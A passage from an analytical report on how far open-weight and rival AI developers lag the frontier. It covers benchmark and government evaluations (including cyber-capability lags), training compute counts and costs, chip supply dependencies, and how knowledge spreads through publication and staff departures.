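| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months, counting from March 2023 |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents, since 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents, since 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

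In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study counts R1. The 17-benchmark comparison sets a series of target scores on each test, and R1 reached several of them 4.3 months after o1-preview did. In the SemiAnalysis average, the original R1 was still 12.1 points short, so the lag was measured to DeepSeek's update of the model in May. Either choice is defensible, because R1 matched o1 in mathematics but not in factual knowledge. Today's lag of about five months looks like slow growth if the early 2025 lag was 4.3 months, but a large drop if it was 8.5. For 2026, the studies give similar lags on public tests, 4 to 6 months in one and 4.8 to 6 in the other.

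The halving pattern also depends on which closed model starts each period. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Cloutier and colleagues judge that DeepSeek V3 matched it that December, with 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. That lag of about 7.5 months is shorter than the 8.5 months they report for the next period. With only three periods, one such substitution would break the pattern, so the current lag on public tests is better established than any trend.

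### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models on its own benchmarks. According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre must also assess "adversary AI systems". In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still trailed the leading American models. In its next major evaluation, in April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

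CAISI uses a method developed for school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a probability of 93 per cent. For Opus 4.6 it is 76 per cent.

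On this scale, V4 Pro came closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's results show.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
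| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro does best on familiar public tests, where all three models score so well that little gap can appear. The two non-public tests separate the models clearly, but so does CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secrecy can't fully explain the pattern. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a sample of the tasks. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain the gaps, because CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA. CAISI had also committed to its tests before seeing the results.

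Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with GPT-5.2, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's programming ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and, in CAISI's earlier evaluation, 60 for the older Opus 4.6. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

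CAISI is not neutral between American and Chinese companies. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's April chart with the roughly constant one on the Artificial Analysis index. But two months later, CAISI published a result for GLM-5.2 that was closer to the leaders, which an agency bent on showing a widening gap would be unlikely to do. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

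### Cybersecurity

Governments watch the lag in cybersecurity especially closely, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

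The range reflects two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second is a simulated company network that the model has to attack step by step. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track during a long task.

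Other estimates are in the same range. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which makes the lag about four months. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months across 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of six to seven months is for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and uses a cyber-only version of its index.

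A model can be ahead in one skill and far behind in another in the same month. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web-page programming, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the leaders at hacking. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never produced an attack that would let it run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

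UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on K3, so their overall estimate of its cyber ability is imprecise. Even so, the headline that China had erased America's lead applied only to what Arena's voters could see, which leaves out some skills that matter to governments.

### Changes of leader among closed developers

Closed developers also lag one another. GPT-5 reached 150 on the ECI on 7 August 2025, and other developers reached that score later, according to the May 2026 list.

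| Developer | First model at 150 or above | Score | Lag behind GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 6.0 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 8.0 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 8.4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview), 20 April 2026 | 150.2 | 8.4 months |

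Meta, an American company with a closed model, took almost as long as Moonshot. Alibaba, whose Max models are closed, reached the mark on the same day as Moonshot. The usual comparison of open-weight Chinese models with the best closed American ones therefore mixes several differences, and neither openness nor nationality alone explains an eight-month lag.

Anthropic's six-month lag also depends heavily on the target. Opus 4.5 scored 0.1 points below 150 in November 2025, and with a target of 149.8, Anthropic's lag would be 3.6 months. Muse Spark and Opus 4.6 scored about 155 at release, so Meta and Anthropic may well have had models above 150 some time earlier.

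The lead on the ECI changed four times between August 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI held it for 103 days with GPT-5, then Google for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI regained it for 70 days, Google for 14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI led again from 5 March until at least the end of May. But two of these changes involved leads of only 0.7 points. If a new leader had to be ahead by a full point, the lead would have changed only twice, to Google in November and back to OpenAI in February.

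Recalculating the index can also reverse past rankings. In the October 2025 edition, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro led OpenAI's o3 by 146.1 to 144.2, but in the May 2026 edition, o3 led by 147.3 to 146.7. The record supports the claim that OpenAI and Google were close for most of this period, but it isn't reliable enough to establish exactly who led when.

Leads may also be shorter because companies release models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new flagship every 213 days in the first of SemiAnalysis's three periods, every 120 days in the second, and about every 51 days in the third.

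Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied 422 models from 59 organisations using Arena's votes. Arena converts the votes into ratings, and when one model leads another by 100 points, people are expected to prefer its answer about 64 per cent of the time. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage shrank by 53 per cent over the tenth-ranked model and by 66 per cent over the fiftieth. One company can hold several places in the ranking, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

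Developers seem to work on their weaknesses. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding or creative writing, its next model gained an extra 4.8 points in that category. Some strengths and weaknesses persisted, however. Raman and colleagues followed 104 combinations of developer and category, and in 29 of them the developer was either stronger in every quarter or weaker in every quarter than its overall level would suggest.

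Two models with the same overall rating can still differ in the one skill a customer needs or a government fears, which affects whether one developer could replace another. The votes may also exaggerate the convergence, because people can't easily tell two models apart if both answer an ordinary question well. Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition on leaderboards caused the ratings to converge.

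### Unreleased models and everyday work

All these lags are measured between release dates. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Adding a wait of that length would raise a measured lag of 4.8 months to about 8.5 months if the follower released its own model as soon as it finished training. Followers also test their models before release, so the correction would be smaller. Since the wait was longer for GPT-4, Cloutier and colleagues reasonably doubt that safety testing explains why catch-up times now look shorter. But outsiders cannot measure a company's lead from a model it has not announced.

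Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to everyday work. Cloutier and colleagues accept that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around its model and partly to abilities that the tests miss. Their tests also favoured GPT-5.2 over Opus 4.5, although they thought GPT-5.2 was no better to use. A lag measured on models alone can therefore be shorter than the lag a customer experiences, and even the customer's lag doesn't show how long they would have waited if the leader had never built its model.

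Price can have the opposite effect. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for an attack on the simulated network. At the developers' advertised prices, these would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra tokens can help a great deal. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of the hacking tasks it could handle, measured by how long they take a human, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek's model might not improve as much, but $85 would pay for about 70 full-length attempts with it. For a user with that budget, the open-weight model may lag less than AISI's comparison suggests.

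## Counts of the developers that can train at the frontier

A follower can take a leader's place only if it can afford a training run of similar size. One way to estimate how many developers can is to count those that already have. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4, so researchers have counted the models above that threshold.

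In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly announced models, from twelve developers, that had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, the American startup Inflection and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) had two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. At higher thresholds, the list includes far fewer developers.

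| Estimated compute of the developer's largest model | Developers | Names |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP or more | 12 | All of those above |
| 2 × 10²⁵ or more | 8 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, ByteDance, Zhipu |
| 5 × 10²⁵ or more | 5 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI |
| 10²⁶ or more | 2 | xAI, Anthropic |

The last row is the least certain. xAI is in it because of Grok-3, for which Epoch AI had good information. Anthropic is in it because of Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 × 10²⁶, with a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. OpenAI and Google may belong in the row too, since the list has no figures for several of their newer models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

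Epoch AI considers the compute estimate high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The calculation is simple if a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training text. For many closed models, Epoch AI had to infer compute from test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve of scores against compute using models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute corresponding to the closed model's score. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This method can overstate how much compute an efficient developer used. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, which performed unusually well for its compute, was 4.6 times too high.

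Other estimates differ even more. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues used a figure of roughly 4 × 10²⁷ in their regression, more than 60 times as much. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out.

A count by compute can also miss developers that matter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make some of the best open-weight models but are not on the list. DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The list does include Inflection, which stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

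### Fixed and relative thresholds

More developers pass a fixed threshold each year as chips improve and budgets grow, and the total never falls. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far, rises as the leader's training runs grow, and developers that don't keep up drop below it. A fixed threshold suits questions about a particular ability, such as how many developers could build something like GPT-4, while a relative one is more useful for assessing who could replace today's leader.

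Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast both. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release. In their model, the largest run takes 5 to 50 per cent of that training compute, and about 90 per cent goes to runs within a factor of ten of the largest. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges.

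| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The steady numbers in the last column follow largely from the assumptions. If total training compute doubles, every run in the model doubles too, so the number of runs close to the largest stays the same. The real figure has varied much more. Kumar and Manning count 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their ranges contain all four figures, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years, so this is a weak test of it.

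Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the cost of the largest cluster of chips. It projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The number of models close to the largest is even harder to predict. Depending on the scenario, between 3 and 56 new models in 2030 would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. The low figure assumes that only one or two developers keep up the investment.

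Both forecasts count models, and one developer can train several. Thirty models above 10²⁶ FLOP could come from as few as five or six companies.

The forecasts for 10²⁵ FLOP seem to have been about right, since the 33 models of mid-2025 already exceeded the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. Outsiders can't properly check the forecasts for 10²⁶. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. In September 2026, it still listed the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's median projection, the largest run should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Developers may have used their new chips for other purposes, or they may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to identify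 larger runs. Their chip supplies had grown so much that secrecy seems at least as likely.

### What a frontier training run costs

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a large training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. DeepSeek's reported hours for V3 imply about 33 per cent on a closely related chip, so the assumption is reasonable. At 40 per cent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours.

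| Training compute | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $140 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 146,000 | $700 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | $1.4 billion |

The method gives a training cost of about $50 million for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when applied to Epoch AI's compute estimate. Amodei has said the model cost "a few $10M's" to train. If a developer got only 20 per cent of the chips' peak speed, each cost in the table would double.

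Developing a model costs far more than its final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases this conclusion on the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. At the fourfold ratio that Cottier estimated for GPT-3 and OPT, developing a model of Grok 4's size would take nearly $3 billion of compute.

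Actual budgets are about that large or larger. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and training compute that year. Many organisations could still pay for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but very few can spend several billion dollars a year on development.

### Computing power and income

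In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Josh You estimated how much computing power the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025. The figures include chips for research, training and serving users. Because the developers use different chips, he converted their chip counts to H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit precision.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent range |
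|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta's AI division | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

By this measure, all five had enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would have occupied about 17 per cent of OpenAI's chips for 100 days, or 47 per cent of xAI's. If any one of the five had stopped, the other four would have had enough computing power to continue at that scale, though they would have had to take chips away from users and other research.

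The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its chips draw, but the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also acknowledges considerable guesswork about how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

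The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI puts the world's working total at roughly 12 to 16 million, so others probably owned half or more. Amazon and Microsoft owned part of that share and could train very large models if they chose to. They mostly rent their chips to others, and a newcomer would have to compete with existing customers for those chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI during 2026 and still not meet demand.

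OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. By the time another developer is ready to replace either company, the budget it has to match will probably be much larger.

The six leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, Epoch AI found. That gap is a poor guide to what the largest can spend, because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can borrow or pay for AI out of their other businesses. ByteDance secured a $30 billion loan in September 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Epoch AI's chip estimates don't yet cover China because its staff know the American industry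 better (Epoch AI, 2026), but it believes that the five American developers had the most computing power in the world in 2025 and 2026.

### Renting from competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies, several of which also own shares in them or compete with them. The table lists Anthropic's largest known commitments.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other connection |
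|---|---|---|
| Google | $200 billion over five years | Anthropic shareholder; makes Gemini |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years | Anthropic shareholder; designs its own AI chips |
| Broadcom | $63 billion by 2027 | Supplies Google's AI chips |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through 2029 | Owns xAI, which makes Grok |

The Google and Broadcom figures come from Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026), which describes the Google agreement as reported but not confirmed. The SpaceX figure comes from the company's filing with the US financial regulator, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive*. The Broadcom and Google sums may overlap, since both companies help supply the same kind of chip.

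The Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts alone average about $65 billion a year. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it is counting on a large rise in revenue to pay for them.

Amazon also invested another $5 billion in Anthropic when the two companies signed their contract in April 2026, with an option to add up to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). GeekWire reported that the rising value of Amazon's Anthropic shares had added $9.5 billion to Amazon's profit in a single quarter of 2025. Amazon therefore gains from Anthropic's growth both as its computing supplier and as a shareholder.

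OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which said in October 2025 that it held about 27 per cent of the company. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and OpenAI received 20 per cent of that revenue until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. It now receives none. OpenAI also rents computing capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed agreements with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

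These contracts tie the developers to one another. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which compete with Gemini. Amazon supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while its own xAI division builds Grok. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would count as five separate developers, but Google could hold back three of the other four if it stopped renting out chips. That makes Google potentially pivotal regardless of Gemini's quality. However, Google would lose a very large income and would presumably have to break long contracts, and its customers have other suppliers, so it seems unlikely to do this in ordinary conditions.

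Renting can also make an individual developer easier to replace, because its chips can go to a competitor. This happened in 2026, when xAI let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. By the estimate above, that is enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 100 days. If a developer slowed down and gave up its rented chips, rivals short of capacity would probably take them. A developer that wanted to slow the whole field would have to keep paying for chips it wasn't using.

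### Shared dependence on chip makers

The developers have some choice of chips. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia, while Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by electrical power, at the end of 2025. Three-quarters of Google's computing power came from its own chip, the TPU, and a fifth of Meta's came from AMD chips. The alternatives to Nvidia are growing fast. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

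There is much less variety among the companies that manufacture the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The chips also need specialized fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of Taiwan would therefore affect all five American developers at once, whichever chips they use.

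Governments can cut off supplies too. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and The Information reported in September 2026 that the Abu Dhabi company G42 was considering American ownership to protect its access to them. Based on more than 1,600 job advertisements, Epoch AI found that Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia but were exploring domestic alternatives.

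Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, may have gone further. It says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors, which the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) would have been "inconceivable in October 2022". We can't tell from the parameter count how much compute the training took, or whether Meituan can match the largest American runs. But if the claim is true, Meituan depends less on American suppliers than developers that rank far above it do. Whether others can do the same depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make. DeepSeek plans a large order from Huawei for a new data centre, but The Information reported that component shortages could delay delivery.

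## Records of how knowledge spreads as companies publish less

Chips are of little use to a developer that doesn't know how to keep a large training run stable or what text to train on. When OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3, much of that knowledge was available in papers. Since 2023, the leading American developers have published less of it. Researchers now have to trace its spread through other records, such as job moves, accusations of copying and the technical reports of Chinese companies.

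### The retreat from publication

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 ran to about 100 pages, mostly test results and safety work. OpenAI described the model as a transformer, trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback. But the company gave "no further details about the architecture", the hardware, the training compute or the data, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

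Some unpublished details may have leaked. In July 2023, SemiAnalysis described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI did not confirm this. If the description was right, the basic design came from papers that Google had already published.

In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind research scientists told the Financial Times that the company's stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

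The scientists were unnamed, and some had left the company, perhaps unhappily. But Google DeepMind's reply acknowledged the change of policy they described, though not the motive. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the company said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

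The delay and the stricter vetting would have different effects. Google published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-1 a year later. If a six-month embargo had held up the paper and OpenAI had still needed a year, GPT-1 would have appeared around December 2018. If reviewers had blocked the paper, OpenAI would have had to wait for someone else to invent an equivalent, which could have taken much longer.

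The vetting may also limit what outsiders learn about the faults of existing models. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's and OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Outside evaluators could fill some of that gap, but Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

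### Transparency scores and counts of papers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Google 6. Meta's score fell while the company was still releasing Llama's weights.

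The 17-point drop probably overstates the change. The team introduced new indicators in 2025, made several old ones harder to satisfy and scored a different set of companies. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent companies in the index, gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

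Google and OpenAI scored zero for information about the model itself, which covers its size, components and architecture. This is the most relevant result for a competitor. The total score is less relevant because it also covers matters such as usage policies and economic impact, which don't help anyone build a model. For example, DeepSeek scored only 32, even though other developers have learned a great deal from its reports.

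The *AI Index*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers more models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four were fully open source, according to a summary by Fudan University. The *AI Index Report 2026* also states that the most capable systems are among the least transparent, although the total number of AI publications kept growing.

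Google still publishes many papers. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) announced over 140 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and its *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) announced over 130. Its *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced over 175 at NeurIPS, the largest such conference. The conference totals in the table come from a tally by the blogger abinzzz (2026), a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) and Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026).

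| Conference | Papers from Google | All accepted papers | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | Over 140 | 3,257 | About 4.3% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Over 175 | 5,290 | About 3.3% |
| ICML 2026 | Over 130 | Over 6,500 | About 2.0% |

Google's share of ICML papers halved mainly because the conference doubled in size. The number of papers from Google fell by perhaps 7 per cent, too little to show that it is publishing much less. But a paper count treats a minor result the same as a breakthrough like the transformer, and DeepMind's publication rules apply to the papers most useful to rivals. Google could withhold its few most important papers and still present over a hundred at the conference.

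Longer records have other limits. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so there is far more public research than when the transformer appeared. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding declined after 2020, but its data end in 2022, before the policy changes at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's work on generative AI had more citations than the work of the top four academic institutions combined. Citations take years to accumulate, so the comparison mostly reflects the period when the company published more freely.

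### What people take with them when they change jobs

DeepMind can delay papers more easily than it can stop researchers from leaving. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, gave Nolan figures on the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Of these, 60 per cent went to three competitors: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

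Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, so it may have missed some staff. It also excluded managers and executives, who may know the most about a company's plans. Nolan reports that DeepMind had a net loss in language and multimodal models, because 19.2 per cent of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6 per cent of joiners. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left, so it would have gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Its problem is that most of the specialists who left know how Gemini works and may now work for a rival.

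The fastest-growing developers bring in the most outside knowledge. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022. At the end of a year of average growth, at least 60 per cent of those staff (1 − 1/2.52) must have joined within the previous twelve months. The same calculation gives 49 per cent for OpenAI and 21 per cent for DeepMind. Many of the newcomers will have come from universities or ordinary software companies, but some bring years of experience from a direct competitor.

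Former employees have also founded several of the main developers. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Two of Mistral's founders had worked on Llama at Meta, and the third, Arthur Mensch, co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. They started the company in April 2023, and by September it had released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the tests Mistral reported. Learning to do that in five months from papers alone would be hard.

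All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded two AI companies, Adept and Essential AI. Jakob Uszkoreit turned to designing medicines, and Illia Polosukhin turned to building a company that became known for its blockchain. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, where he worked on o1. Noam Shazeer founded the chatbot company Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024 to help lead Gemini, and left for OpenAI in June 2026.

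The same month, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised $1.1 billion. Investors can therefore create a well-funded competitor around one person's knowledge, although Silver's company has not yet shown that it can build a frontier model.

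Google uses contracts to delay some staff from joining competitors. Some senior DeepMind staff must spend up to a year on paid leave first, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google called its contracts standard and said it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, one of the loudest critics of the non-competes, had left DeepMind to lead AI work at Microsoft, which competes with DeepMind for staff.

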